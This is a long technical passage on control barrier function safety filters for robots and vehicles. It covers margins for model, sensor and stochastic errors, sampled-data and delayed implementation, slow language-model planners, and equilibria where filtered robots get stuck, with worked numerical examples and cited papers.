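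Alan and colleagues rule this out in their theorem by requiring the margin to cover the error for every possible input as well as for every time and state on the edge of the safe set. A designer can meet this requirement in two ways. If the actuators limit |u₂| to 10 m/s, a constant margin of 0.5 m/s is enough, but it keeps the robot 25 cm from the wall even when it is not moving sideways. The alternative is a margin that depends on the command:

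u₁ − 0.05|u₂| ≥ −2x₁

This constraint is equivalent to two linear ones, one for each sign of u₂, so the filter remains a quadratic program. Suppose the robot is at the wall and the upstream controller commands 10 m/s towards it and 10 m/s sideways, in the direction that leaks towards the wall. The filter replaces this command with the closest permitted input, which is 9.5 m/s sideways and 0.47 m/s away from the wall. The outward velocity exactly cancels the leak. The margin is zero when the robot is not moving sideways.

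*Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) deals with a broader class of such errors. It assumes that a graph of the delivered input against the requested one lies between two straight lines through the origin, as when a motor delivers between 80% and 120% of each request. With several inputs, the assumption also allows a command on one channel to affect the input delivered on another, as in the robot example.

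Multiplicative errors matter most when the machine needs its full actuator strength. The car that can brake at 5 m/s² is at the edge of its safe set when travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the wall. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 9 m/s. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026) addresses this combination of limited actuators and unknown parameters in both f and g. The software estimates the parameters while the system runs, calculates a guaranteed bound on each estimation error, and tightens the backup controller's predicted trajectory accordingly.

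### Margins fitted to data

Engineers often measure the model error because they cannot derive it. Suppose they record the two-directional robot for a month under a controller that drives it sideways at no more than 1 m/s. The error in x₁' never exceeds 0.05 m/s, so they choose that as the margin. If a new controller then drives the robot sideways at 10 m/s, a speed absent from the data, the error is 0.5 m/s and the robot can intrude by 0.225 m.

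*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the margin while the robot runs. The filter works in discrete time steps and predicts the next value of h. After each step, it records the barrier loss, which is the amount by which the actual value fell short of the prediction. It also keeps a score for every candidate margin. The score starts at 1, rises a little when the loss is within the margin and drops sharply when it is not.

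In one example, engineers want evidence that the probability of a loss exceeding a margin is below 10%. The software multiplies a score by 1.05 after each success and by 0.55 after each failure, so 62 successes in a row bring it above 20. If the failure probability were at least 10% at every step, the score could not grow on average, and Ville's inequality would limit the probability that it ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. This limit holds even if the engineers check the score after every step.

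The method does not assume that the steps are independent or that their distribution stays the same. The upstream controller can be any policy, including a random one, that chooses its command using only information available before the next disturbance. The method is therefore much better suited to a learned controller than a fixed test set is.

However, a high score only shows that the margin was good enough at some earlier time. To use it for the next step, Trakas and colleagues need a bound on how much the failure probability can have increased since then. If somebody has replaced the mild controller with a fast one, this bound has to cover the change. The method also needs a fallback margin that is large enough in every state, which the filter uses until a smaller one passes the test. Engineers therefore still need a worst-case bound from another source, and the data only let them be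 less cautious than that bound requires.

### An uncertain state

An ordinary sensor error affects the filter in the same way as the falsified distance readings in the earlier example. If the sensor can overstate the distance by up to 10 cm, the filter may permit u = −2x − 0.2. This is the same velocity as with the 0.2 m/s disturbance, so the robot can again end up 10 cm past the line.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats measurement errors in general as actuator errors, because a controller that receives a wrong state sends a different input from the one it would have sent with the right state. For a suitably modified filter, the paper proves that small errors leave the original safe set invariant and larger ones leave an inflated set invariant.

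The remedy is to choose an input that satisfies the barrier condition at every state consistent with the measurement. For the robot, this means subtracting 10 cm from each reading. *Control Barrier Function Meets Interval Analysis* (2021) tightens the condition to cover a bounded error in the estimated state and a bounded difference between the requested and delivered inputs.

The effect of a speed sensor error on a car depends on how fast the car is moving. If the sensor reads 1 m/s too low, the filter underestimates the stopping distance by 0.9 m at 5 m/s and by 3.9 m at 20 m/s. The upstream controller chooses the speed, so a margin that is adequate for a planner that drives slowly may be too small for one that drives fast. To guarantee safety for all planners, the designer has to size the margin for the error at the highest speed the filter permits, or make the margin depend on speed.

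### Estimating the disturbance

A constant worst-case margin is wasteful if the disturbance is usually small or changes slowly. A disturbance observer reduces the waste by estimating the disturbance from its effects. For the robot with x' = u + d, the software runs a copy of the model with state ξ and compares it with the real robot:

d̂ = λ(x − ξ), ξ' = u + d̂

Differentiating the first equation gives d̂' = λ(d − d̂), so the estimate d̂ moves towards the true disturbance at a rate set by λ. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, bound the remaining error. If the disturbance never exceeds δ_d and never changes faster than δ_v per second, then

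|d − d̂| ≤ δ_d e^(−λt) + (δ_v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

Suppose d is at most 0.2 m/s, changes by at most 0.05 m/s per second, and λ = 5 per second. After one second, the error is at most 0.011 m/s. The filter can then add d̂ to the predicted velocity and subtract only this bound. The robot can come within about a centimetre of the wall whatever the disturbance is, whereas the fixed margin can keep it up to 20 cm away.

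van Wijk and colleagues combine the observer with a backup controller. In their simulations, a vehicle with limited acceleration faced a disturbance of unknown direction while its primary controller always accelerated towards the unsafe side. The filter kept the vehicle safe and allowed higher speeds than an earlier version that assumed the worst disturbance at all times.

The observer needs known bounds on the disturbance's size and rate of change, and it assumes that the state measurement is exact. With λ = 5, a sudden 1 cm measurement error immediately shifts the estimate by 0.05 m/s. A larger λ makes the estimate follow the disturbance more quickly but amplifies such errors.

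The bound on the disturbance's rate of change makes the guarantee depend on the upstream controller again. In the two-directional example, the unmodelled term is 0.05u₂, which jumps whenever u₂ does. If the upstream controller suddenly commands a sideways speed of 10 m/s while the robot is at the wall, the disturbance jumps by 0.5 m/s. With λ = 5, the robot intrudes by about 5 cm before the estimate catches up. This is much less than 25 cm, but a theorem that assumes a slowly changing disturbance doesn't cover such a jump. The designer can either limit how fast u₂ may change or add the input-dependent margin to the observer's margin.

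Actuator limits also make the margin harder to choose. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) combines an observer with torque limits and an exact test of whether a safe input exists at the current state. In a simulation with a limit of 1.18 newton-metres, the filter always had a safe input for all 16 combinations of extreme model parameters. At the tightest moment, only about 0.007 newton-metres remained, so a slightly larger margin could have left the filter without a safe input.

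### Random forces

Some disturbances have no useful upper bound. Engineers often model turbulence, vibration or many small impacts as

dx = u dt + σ dW

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over t seconds has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t. If the robot's motors are off and σ is 0.03 metres per square root of a second, its position after one second has a standard deviation of 3 cm. A normal distribution has no maximum, so no finite margin covers every outcome. Random commands did not cause this problem, because the filter corrects them.

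*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) contained a theorem that appeared to solve the problem. It replaced h' in the barrier condition with the expected rate of change of h and concluded that the system stays safe with probability 1 for all time. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this claim for functions such as h, which are zero at the edge of the safe set.

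The counterexample has no control. Let x be Brownian motion and h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −h for every positive h, so the condition holds throughout the interior of the safe set. But a path that starts at x = 1 has about a 32% chance of reaching zero within one second and about a 92% chance within 100 seconds. The condition restricts only the average motion, so individual paths can still cross the edge.

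The error in the proof was in an induction over time. The induction divided time into periods that begin and end when h crosses a fixed positive level, and extended a bound from one period to the next. This works only if the periods together cover all of time. But once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in every interval starting at that moment, however short. All the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, as So and colleagues show, and the induction never gets past the first one.

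They also prove that a version based on a reciprocal function such as 1/h does guarantee safety with probability 1. Near the edge, it requires an average speed away from the edge of about σ²/h. With σ = 0.03, this is about 0.9 m/s at a distance of 1 mm and 90 m/s at 0.01 mm, so every real motor eventually reaches its limit. If the speed grows only in proportion to 1/√h, the path can still reach the edge, even though the speed is unlimited.

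### A probability for a finite time

Because a robot's motors have limited force, a long enough run of unfavorable random disturbances can always push it out of the safe set. Even if this is very unlikely at any given moment, it becomes likely over a long enough time, so engineers usually bound the probability that it happens within a given period.

One can derive such a bound for the filter with the 0.2 m/s margin, u ≥ −2x + 0.2. Define a danger score B = e^(−kx) with k = 2 × 0.1/σ², or about 222 per metre. It is almost zero far from the wall and equals 1 at the wall. By Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian motion, the expected rate of change of B is

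k e^(−kx)(kσ²/2 − u) ≤ k e^(−kx)(2x − 0.1)

The right-hand side has a maximum, c, of about 0.000011 per second, which occurs 5.5 cm from the wall. The score can therefore rise by at most c per second on average, so the sum of B and c times the remaining time cannot rise on average. For a time horizon of T seconds, this sum starts at almost exactly cT if the robot starts one metre from the wall. It is at least 1 if the robot reaches the wall. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the robot reaches the wall within T seconds is therefore at most about cT.

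This probability is at most 0.07% for a minute and 4% for an hour. After about 25 hours, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The bound is also sensitive to the noise level. If σ is really 0.05, it exceeds 1 after 74 seconds. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, also calculate the probability of staying safe and examine what happens when the noise level changes. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) bounds the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps without assuming a particular noise distribution.

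The calculation of c used only the filter's lower limit on u, so the bound is the same for every upstream controller, including a random or hostile one. The bound requires the controller to choose each command before the next random push and without information about it. Otherwise the noise may not average to zero given what the controller knows, and B could rise faster.

Predicting the gusts would not help an opponent in front of a single wall, because driving at the filter's limit already brings the robot as close to the wall as possible, whatever the gusts. In a corridor with two walls, an opponent that could predict them would gain an advantage by waiting beside whichever wall the next gust was going to push the robot towards. A real controller might have this advantage if it received data from a wind sensor that the designer had not considered when choosing the noise model.

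## Digital implementation at a finite sampling rate

Every filter so far has adjusted its input continuously as the state changed. A real filter runs on a computer that reads the sensors, solves the quadratic program, sends an input to the motors and starts again T seconds later. Between updates, the motors keep applying the last input, which engineers call a zero-order hold.

The filter therefore enforces the barrier condition only at the updates. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that the continuous-time guarantee would require the computer to solve the program infinitely fast. They add that many robots have worked well without this, especially when T was small. How small T must be depends on the machine and on h. If T is too large, the size of the violation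 depends on what the upstream controller commands.

### The wall example with a held input

Take the robot at distance x from a wall again, with x' = u, h = x and a top speed of 10 m/s. At each update the filter reads x and sends u = max(u_nom, −γx). If the upstream controller asks for the fastest possible approach, the filter sends −γx as long as the motors can deliver it, and T seconds later the robot is at

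x_next = x − γxT = (1 − γT)x

The robot stays in front of the wall if and only if γT ≤ 1. With γ = 10 per second and T = 0.05 s, the distance halves at every update, from 1 m to 0.5 m to 0.25 m, and never reaches zero.

With T = 0.2 s, γT is 2, and a robot that starts 1 m before the wall is 1 m beyond it at the next update. The input of −10 m/s satisfies the barrier condition when the filter chooses it, but 0.02 s later the robot is 0.8 m from the wall, where the limit is 8 m/s, and it is still moving at 10 m/s. If the wall is only a line on the floor, the filter then sends the robot back at 10 m/s, and the robot keeps swinging from one side to the other while the upstream controller commands full speed.

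When γT ≤ 1, the robot is safe under every upstream controller, because even the fastest command the filter allows cannot carry it past the wall before the next update. When γT > 1, safety depends on the upstream controller. If the controller never commands more than 1 m/s and γ = 10, the filter passes its commands unchanged until the robot is 10 cm from the wall. In the worst case, an update occurs at exactly that distance, and 0.2 seconds later the robot is 10 cm beyond the wall. In general, a controller that commands at most M metres per second can cause a breach of up to M(T − 1/γ). With the same filter, a controller that commands up to 10 m/s can therefore cause a breach of one metre.

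### Commands that pass for a whole period

The rule γT ≤ 1 is enough for the wall because h falls at a constant rate while the motors hold the input. With a curved h, the rate changes during the hold, and the rule can fail badly.

The corridor example has walls at x = −1 and x = 1, with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = 2h. At a sampling period of T = 0.2 s, the gain times the period is only 0.4. But at the centre of the corridor L_g h = −2x is zero, so the filter passes every command, including 10 m/s to the right. By the next update the robot is at x = 2, a metre past the wall. A continuous filter would have started slowing it about 10 cm from the centre.

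Brunke and co-authors simulated this problem with a linear model identified from quadrotor data and an elliptical safe set. The filter ran every millisecond, and the upstream controller sent a constant command. The system still left the safe set, because its trajectory reached states where L_g h = 0 and the filter let the unsafe command through. One of their remedies moves the input towards that of a known safe controller as L_g h becomes small.

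*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) describes the filter as inactive at such states and shows that a small but nonzero L_g h can have the same effect. It replaces the single function with several, chosen to keep the filter active. For the corridor, the designer could use 1 − x and 1 + x, whose gradients are never zero. The speed limit at the centre is then 2 m/s in either direction, so the robot moves at most 40 cm in 0.2 seconds, and the argument for a single wall applies to each side. On a real quadrotor, the filter with one function chattered and let the aircraft leave the safe set, while the filter with several functions kept it inside.

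### Safe at every sample and unsafe in between

Another approach is to predict where the held input will take the system and test h there. A discrete-time CBF imposes the condition

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − c)h(x), with 0 < c ≤ 1

If h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative at every later sample. For the wall, the condition is the earlier rule with c = γT. At the centre of the corridor, with T = 0.2 s and c = 0.4, the condition limits the speed to about 3.2 m/s, because the prediction includes the curvature of h.

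The condition does not restrict what happens between samples. Suppose a robot is 1 m from the centre of a round pillar with a radius of 0.5 m, and h is the distance to the centre minus 0.5 m. If the robot drives straight at the pillar at 10 m/s for 0.2 seconds, its predicted position is 1 m from the centre on the far side. The value of h is 0.5 m at both samples, so the command satisfies the condition, but the robot would hit the pillar after 0.05 seconds.

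This problem arises in practice with fast machines. Garg and colleagues simulated a satellite whose orbit took it within a kilometre of a piece of debris. Without a correction, the satellite was inside the forbidden zone for only 0.14 seconds. They estimate that a controller checking the predicted orbit point by point would need more than 10,000 points to cover the same prediction horizon.

A margin on h at the sampling times can guarantee safety between them. Suppose the state's speed is at most M and the norm of the gradient of h is at most H. Then h changes at a rate of at most HM, and so by at most HMT during one sampling period T. If h is at least HMT at the next sample, it cannot have been negative at any time since the previous sample.

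Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with State and Input*, build this margin into the prediction test. For a linear α, their condition is

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − c)h(x) + δ, with δ ≥ HMT

Since (1 − c)h(x) is never negative in the safe set, the next value of h is at least δ, and the system stays safe throughout the period. The bound M applies to every admissible input, so the result holds for any nominal command.

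The margin is larger than necessary if h is at least δ when the filter takes over. In that case δ = HMT/2 is enough, because h would have to fall by δ and then rise by δ to reach zero and return to δ within one period. The method can still be conservative. For the robot in front of the wall, with T = 0.05 s, H = 1 and M = 10, the full margin is 50 cm. The robot then has to stay half a metre from the wall with c = 1 and a full metre with c = 0.5, although a flat wall needs no margin when γT ≤ 1.

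Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle that started at 2 m/s, 10 m from a position limit, with T = 0.1 s and δ = 0.01. The vehicle stayed within the limit, but their lemma would require δ to be at least 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the theorem does not cover this run.

Unlike the continuous condition, the prediction includes the input even when h has relative degree two, because an acceleration command a held for T seconds changes the next position by ½aT². The method can also handle limits that involve the input itself. In a second simulation, a vehicle crossed uneven ground where the risk of rolling over depended on its commanded speed and turning rate. It satisfied the rollover limit only with the filter.

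The designer still has to show that a suitable input exists at every state, and one sampling period is usually far too short to stop a fast car. The prediction is also generally nonlinear in u, so a quadratic program can no longer be relied on. Tan and colleagues suggest linearising the model, integrating it numerically or simulating many inputs in parallel. They also suggest adding any bound on the prediction error to δ.

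### Adding the margin to the continuous condition

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, keep the constraint linear in the input. In the sign convention used here, their filter enforces at each update

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) + ν

where the margin ν covers everything that can change before the next update. They compare several ways of calculating it.

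The first-order version uses the distance the state can travel in one period, which is at most MT. If L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) changes by at most L per unit of distance, then a margin of ν = LMT is enough to keep the original barrier condition true throughout the period. For the wall, only α(h) = γh changes, so L = γ = 10. With T = 0.05 s, the margin is 5 m/s, and the filter enforces u ≥ −10x + 5. This again keeps the robot 50 cm from the wall.

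The second-order version does not try to preserve the barrier condition between updates, only h ≥ 0. Suppose the second derivative of h is never below −η. After τ seconds of a held input, h is then at least h(x) + h'τ − ½ητ², where h' is the rate at the update. The filter uses α(h) = (c/T)h with 0 < c ≤ 1, and ν = ½ηT. Substituting its lower limit for h' gives

h ≥ (1 − cτ/T)h(x) + ½ητ(T − τ)

Both terms are nonnegative for every τ between 0 and T, so the system stays safe throughout the period. For the wall, η = 0, so the margin is zero and the condition becomes u ≥ −cx/T, which is the rule γT ≤ 1.

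In the corridor, h'' = −2u², so η = 200 at a top speed of 10 m/s. With c = 1, the filter stops all movement towards a wall at a distance of about 13 cm when T = 0.05 s and about 5 mm when T = 0.01 s. The excluded part of the safe set, measured in h, shrinks in proportion to T², while the first-order margin shrinks only in proportion to T.

The difference was large when Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table shows how far inside the safe set each method may stop the robot's approach, in the units of h and with the most favourable choice of α. The first row is an older method whose margin grows exponentially with T.

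| Method | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older exponential margin | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| First-order margin | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Second-order margin | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

At T = 0.1, the older and first-order margins made the robot turn away from its target. With the second-order margin, the robot reached the target and also drove through a gap 0.3 units wide, where it stopped under the best of the other methods.

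Garg and colleagues warn that too large a margin can leave the filter without an admissible input. In the corridor with T = 0.2 s and c = 1, the second-order condition at the centre is h' ≥ 15, but h' is zero there whatever the robot does. The filter would reject even standing still, because the margin is calculated for the worst-case speed, not the speed being checked. Breeden and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit on T below which a suitable input always exists. They assume that, without the margin, some input satisfies the barrier condition with a fixed amount to spare at every safe state.

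### A proof that brings the upstream controller back

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) starts from the common belief that fast sampling causes only small violations. It treats the hold as a measurement error, since the motors receive an input computed for an earlier state. This error is at most BT, where B bounds the speed of the state and T is the sampling period. The error can lower h' by at most a constant times BT, so the violation shrinks with T, just as it shrinks with the size of a small disturbance.

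To remove the violation, they add (1/ε)L_g h(x)ᵀ to the filter's output, which pushes the system towards larger h. In the wall example with γ = 10 and T = 0.2 s, adding a velocity of 5 m/s away from the wall is enough. The robot that ended up a metre behind the wall now stops exactly at it. But the term also acts when the upstream controller commands the robot to stand still in the middle of the room, so the robot drives away from the wall at 5 m/s.

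In the paper's simulation, a 1,650 kg car follows another travelling at 13.89 m/s, while the upstream controller's target speed is 22 m/s. Slow sampling led to violations, and the adjusted controller avoided them when it sampled fast enough. In an event-triggered version, the computer monitors the barrier condition and chooses a new input only when the old one is about to violate it. This reduces the number of input updates, but the sensors still have to track the state between them.

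The proof assumes that the held input stays close to the input the controller would choose at the current state, as long as the state has changed little since the last sample. This assumption is the main weakness for a filter behind an arbitrary upstream controller, because it requires the complete controller, including the upstream policy, to be Lipschitz. A language model or a coin toss does not meet this requirement, since its command can jump by 20 m/s between two nearly identical states. Brunke and colleagues call a similar assumption restrictive and point out that a tighter barrier condition can replace it.

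The margins of Breeden and colleagues do not rely on the assumption. Their proof compares the barrier condition at two nearby states for the same held input, so it depends on f, g, h, α and the actuator limits but not on how the upstream controller would have reacted. The zero-order CBF is independent of the upstream controller for the same reason. A designer who wants a guarantee for every upstream controller should therefore choose one of these methods, even if a smooth controller would allow a smaller margin.

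### Computation and input delay

Solving the program and sending the result to the motors both take time. For two simulated cars at an intersection, Garg and colleagues measured an average of 1.1 milliseconds for a simple CBF filter and 6.1 milliseconds for one that uses predicted paths. A model predictive controller, which optimises a whole sequence of future inputs, took 400 milliseconds. A robot moving at 10 m/s covers about 1 cm, 6 cm and 4 m in these times.

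A delay can make a filter unsafe even when it updates fast enough to be safe without one. In the wall example with γ = 10 and T = 0.05 s, the distance halved at every update. If each input instead takes effect one period late and the robot starts at rest, its distances at successive updates are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.25 m. The robot crosses the wall because its speed is always based on its distance one period earlier. Reducing γT to 0.25 would prevent the crossing, but the robot would approach the wall more slowly.

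*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) avoids this drawback by predicting the state. If the delay is n periods, the computer stores the last n inputs it sent, simulates their effect from the current measurement, and applies the barrier condition at the predicted state. In the example, the filter would calculate x + Tu_old, where u_old is the input that has been sent but has not yet taken effect, and use the result to limit the new speed. Once the first input has taken effect, the distance again halves at every update. The computer stores the inputs after filtering, so the prediction requires no model of the upstream controller.

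The method needs an accurate model, because the filter cannot correct anything that happens during the delay. The system must also stay safe with zero input until the first command arrives. To keep the system safe while each input is held constant, Singletary and colleagues require the input to satisfy the barrier condition at every state the system could reach within one period under any admissible input. If no input satisfies this requirement near the edge of the safe set, a backup controller takes over.

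The approach was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot that had to stay within 50 cm of a fixed point. With the ordinary condition, the robot stayed within that limit at 40 updates per second, but not at 20 or with an input delay of 30 milliseconds. The stricter condition kept it within the limit.

### Slow planners and fast filters

A language model may need several seconds to produce a command, and the robot moves in the meantime. This delay does not weaken the guarantee as long as the filter keeps running at its own rate. At each update, the filter combines a fresh state measurement with the last nominal command it received. That command may be outdated, but the proof holds for any nominal command.

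Suppose the upstream controller sends −10 m/s and then nothing for two seconds, while the filter runs every 0.05 seconds with γ = 10. The robot starts 1 m from the wall. The filter reduces the robot's speed at each of the 40 updates, so the robot is still in front of the wall when the next command arrives. It would also stay in front of the wall if the connection to the language model failed altogether, though it might do something useless with the old command, such as waiting there.

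A programmer can easily lose this protection by calling the filter only when a new command arrives, which makes the period T two seconds. The filter approves −10 m/s once, when the robot is 1 m from the wall, and the motors hold that velocity until the robot is 19 m beyond the wall. The same thing happens if the filter runs every 0.05 seconds but uses the position that the language model received with its last camera image. The filter then approves −10 m/s forty times, each time using the old distance of 1 m.

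Every measurement that enters h, such as the hazard positions in Agarwal's experiment, must therefore be no older than the design assumes. If a person walks at 1.5 m/s and the filter updates their position every 0.2 seconds, the stored position can be off by 30 cm, no matter how often the filter solves its program.

The designer also has to set T to the longest possible interval between updates, not the average, because a single delay on a shared processor can cause a collision. If the robot can stop at once, a separate timer can limit T by stopping the motors when an update is late. A machine with inertia needs a braking manoeuvre that works without the filter, and enough room to complete it.

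## What the upstream controller still decides

The proof assumes that a safe input always exists, the model and measurements are accurate enough, and the computer is fast enough. If all of these assumptions hold, the state stays in C, but the upstream controller decides where in C it goes. Permitted commands pass unchanged, so the controller can choose any trajectory the barrier condition permits, including the worst one.

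A designer therefore has to accept that the machine may enter any state in C it can reach, and may stay there. Suppose a warehouse robot has to keep half a metre from the shelves, and h measures only that distance. The upstream controller can park the robot in front of the fire exit, and the filter will not intervene. The designer can exclude the area in front of the exit from C, but then the robot can't drive through it either. A rule that lets the robot pass through but not wait there for more than ten seconds needs a clock as an extra state variable, because position alone does not show how long the robot has been there.

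Invariance also does not guarantee that a robot reaches its goal. A robot that never moves satisfies invariance, and the filter sometimes stops a robot that would otherwise have arrived.

### A robot stuck in front of a disc

A robot moves in a plane with x' = u. It starts at (3, 0), and its goal is (−3, 0), directly behind a disc-shaped obstacle with a radius of one metre, centred at the origin. The upstream controller commands a velocity equal to the goal position minus the current position, so the commanded speed increases with distance from the goal. Let r be the robot's distance from the centre of the disc, h = r − 1 and α(h) = 2h. The filter then limits the robot's speed towards the disc to 2(r − 1) and leaves its motion around the disc unchanged.

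The upstream controller first commands 6 m/s straight at the disc, and the filter reduces this to 4 m/s. The gap then shrinks as 2e^(−2t) and is 5 mm after three seconds. The robot comes to rest at (1, 0), where the upstream controller keeps commanding 4 m/s towards the goal and the filter keeps replacing this with zero, so the robot is safe but stuck.

Control theorists call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* shows that this kind of filter can create one only at the edge of C. The filter must be active there, because the nominal command would otherwise keep the system moving. An active filter makes h' = −α(h), but a system at rest has h' = 0, so h must be zero. Changing α, or choosing a different h for the same safe set, does not remove the equilibrium.

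In this example the robot gets stuck only if it starts exactly on the line. Let θ be its angle around the disc, measured from the side where it started. The part of the command that points around the disc is 3 sin θ, so

θ' = 3 sin θ / r

On the line, θ stays zero, but any deviation grows. A robot that starts one millimetre to the side is a quarter of the way around the disc after about 3.4 seconds, and then continues to the goal. The point (1, 0) is a saddle point, which attracts the robot along one line and repels it in other directions. In practice, sensor noise would usually free the robot after a short delay.

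Tuning a continuous feedback controller cannot remove the last such point. If the robot passes the disc on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, there must be starting points in between from which it does neither. A planner with memory avoids the problem by choosing a side. If it sends the robot to (0, 2) and then to the goal at 1 m/s, the robot stays at least 1.66 m from the centre. The filter does not intervene, and the robot arrives after 7.2 seconds.

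### When the stuck point attracts other robots

A small change in the upstream controller can turn the saddle point into a trap. Suppose the controller tries harder to stay on the straight line and multiplies its sideways correction by K, so that u_nom = (−3 − x₁, −Kx₂). At the edge of the disc, the angle now changes at the rate

θ' = sin θ (3 − (K − 1) cos θ)

Near θ = 0 the bracketed term is 4 − K, so if K is greater than 4, a robot that has started to slide around the disc slides back. With K = 6, even a robot that starts at (3, 1), a metre to the side, ends up at (1, 0). Without the disc, both versions of the controller reach the goal from every starting point, so tests in an empty room would not reveal the difference.

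Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved a general condition for such traps. Their program represents the goal with a soft constraint instead of a separate nominal command. The constraint requires a function V to decrease until it reaches zero at the goal, but the program can relax it for a penalty. For a robot with x' = u, an equilibrium at the obstacle's edge attracts nearby robots if V curves more strongly there than the obstacle does. In that case, a robot would have to increase V for a while to go around the obstacle.

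In their example, V weighted deviations in one direction six times as heavily as in the other, and a robot that started far from a round obstacle still got stuck on it. To prevent this, they rotate V around the goal when the robot nears the edge, so that the pull towards the goal never lines up with the push away from the obstacle. They prove that no equilibria remain at the edge, and in their simulations the robot reached the goal from every starting point shown.

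*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* also shows that, for a single bounded obstacle in the plane, the equilibria include one more saddle point than traps, except in borderline cases. For example, the disc with K = 6 has one trap, at (1, 0), and two saddle points, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8).

Traps can occur without any obstacle. In another example from the paper, a robot has to stay inside a circular room, and its nominal controller steers it along a curved path to the goal. At the point (3, 3) on the wall, this controller commands the velocity (9, 3), which points straight into the wall. The filter cancels this velocity, so the robot stops, and robots that start nearby end up at the same point. Changing the nominal controller does not always remove the trap. In the paper's example of a system with one input and a cup-shaped obstacle, a trap exists for every linear nominal controller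 that would otherwise reach the goal, though a nonlinear one might avoid it.

A filtered machine can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. The paper constructs a three-dimensional system with a limit cycle, a closed path on the surface of a ball that the system repeats forever, about once every 6.3 seconds. The calculation for the disc also applies here and shows that a machine slightly off this path drifts away from it, so few starting points would lead to endless circling. In the plane, a linear α with a steep enough slope rules out limit cycles.

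### Tuning the nominal controller

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* searches for a nominal controller that works well with its filter. The software simulates the filtered system from 512 random starts and measures how far each trajectory stays from the goal. To reduce this distance, it adjusts the controller's gains, the slope of α, and the weights the filter uses to measure the size of a correction. A constraint on the search ensures that the nominal controller would reach the goal without the filter.

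The experiments used a robot with x' = u in three settings. In a circular room, the initial controller had a trap on the wall, and the researchers observed no undesired equilibria after training. With one round obstacle, training removed the trap and apparently left a single unstable equilibrium, which is the best possible result in that setting. In the hardest setting, a box with five elliptical obstacles, three traps became unstable or disappeared, and every simulated trajectory reached the goal. This evidence comes from sampled starting points for a very simple robot, whereas the safety of the same trajectories is proven.

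A more radical solution is to design a nominal controller that never triggers the filter. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives one for linear systems and proves that it is safe and reaches the goal exponentially fast from anywhere. The filter would then intervene only if someone replaced the controller, and the new controller would need its own proof that it reaches the goal.

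### States that h does not constrain

Getting stuck is at least a quiet failure. The filter can also drive part of the machine to extremes, as in the systems that Choi and colleagues examine. Their simplest example has three states:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u, x₃' = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

The constraint is x₁ ≥ 0, and x₃ is an internal state, which h does not restrict. Since the input appears only in the second derivative of x₁, the filter uses the high-order construction and keeps both x₁ and ψ = x₂ + 2x₁ nonnegative. In these terms, the third equation is

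x₃' = ax₃ + x₁ + ψ

The last two terms can only push x₃ up. If a = −1, x₃ decays by itself and stays bounded as long as x₁ and ψ do. If a = 1, x₃' ≥ x₃, so a positive x₃ grows at least as fast as e^t whatever the upstream controller commands. Without the filter, the controller brought all three states to their targets in both cases, but to bring a positive x₃ down when a = 1, it has to make 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, which the filter does not allow.

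According to Choi and colleagues, x₁ would have stayed nonnegative in these simulations even without the filter, which intervened only because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

The paper's minimum-phase conditions describe when this can be avoided. Let μ ≥ 0 be the amount by which the filtered input exceeds what the barrier condition requires. If μ is held constant, h settles at a constant value, and only the internal states keep moving, driven by μ. In the example, they follow x₃' = ax₃ + μ/2. The CBF meets the conditions if some rule for choosing a nonnegative μ makes the internal states settle. For linear systems with one input, such a rule exists only if the internal states would settle without help from μ, which here means a < 0.

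The whole state can stay bounded under the filter if the condition holds for all internal states, the internal states settle strongly enough, and the gains in the barrier condition are large enough. The theorem shows that a suitable permitted input exists, but the upstream controller may command a different one. Even with a = −1, the controller can drive x₁, and x₃ with it, to ever larger values without violating x₁ ≥ 0. Choi and colleagues therefore conclude that, unlike the safety result, a boundedness result cannot cover every nominal command.

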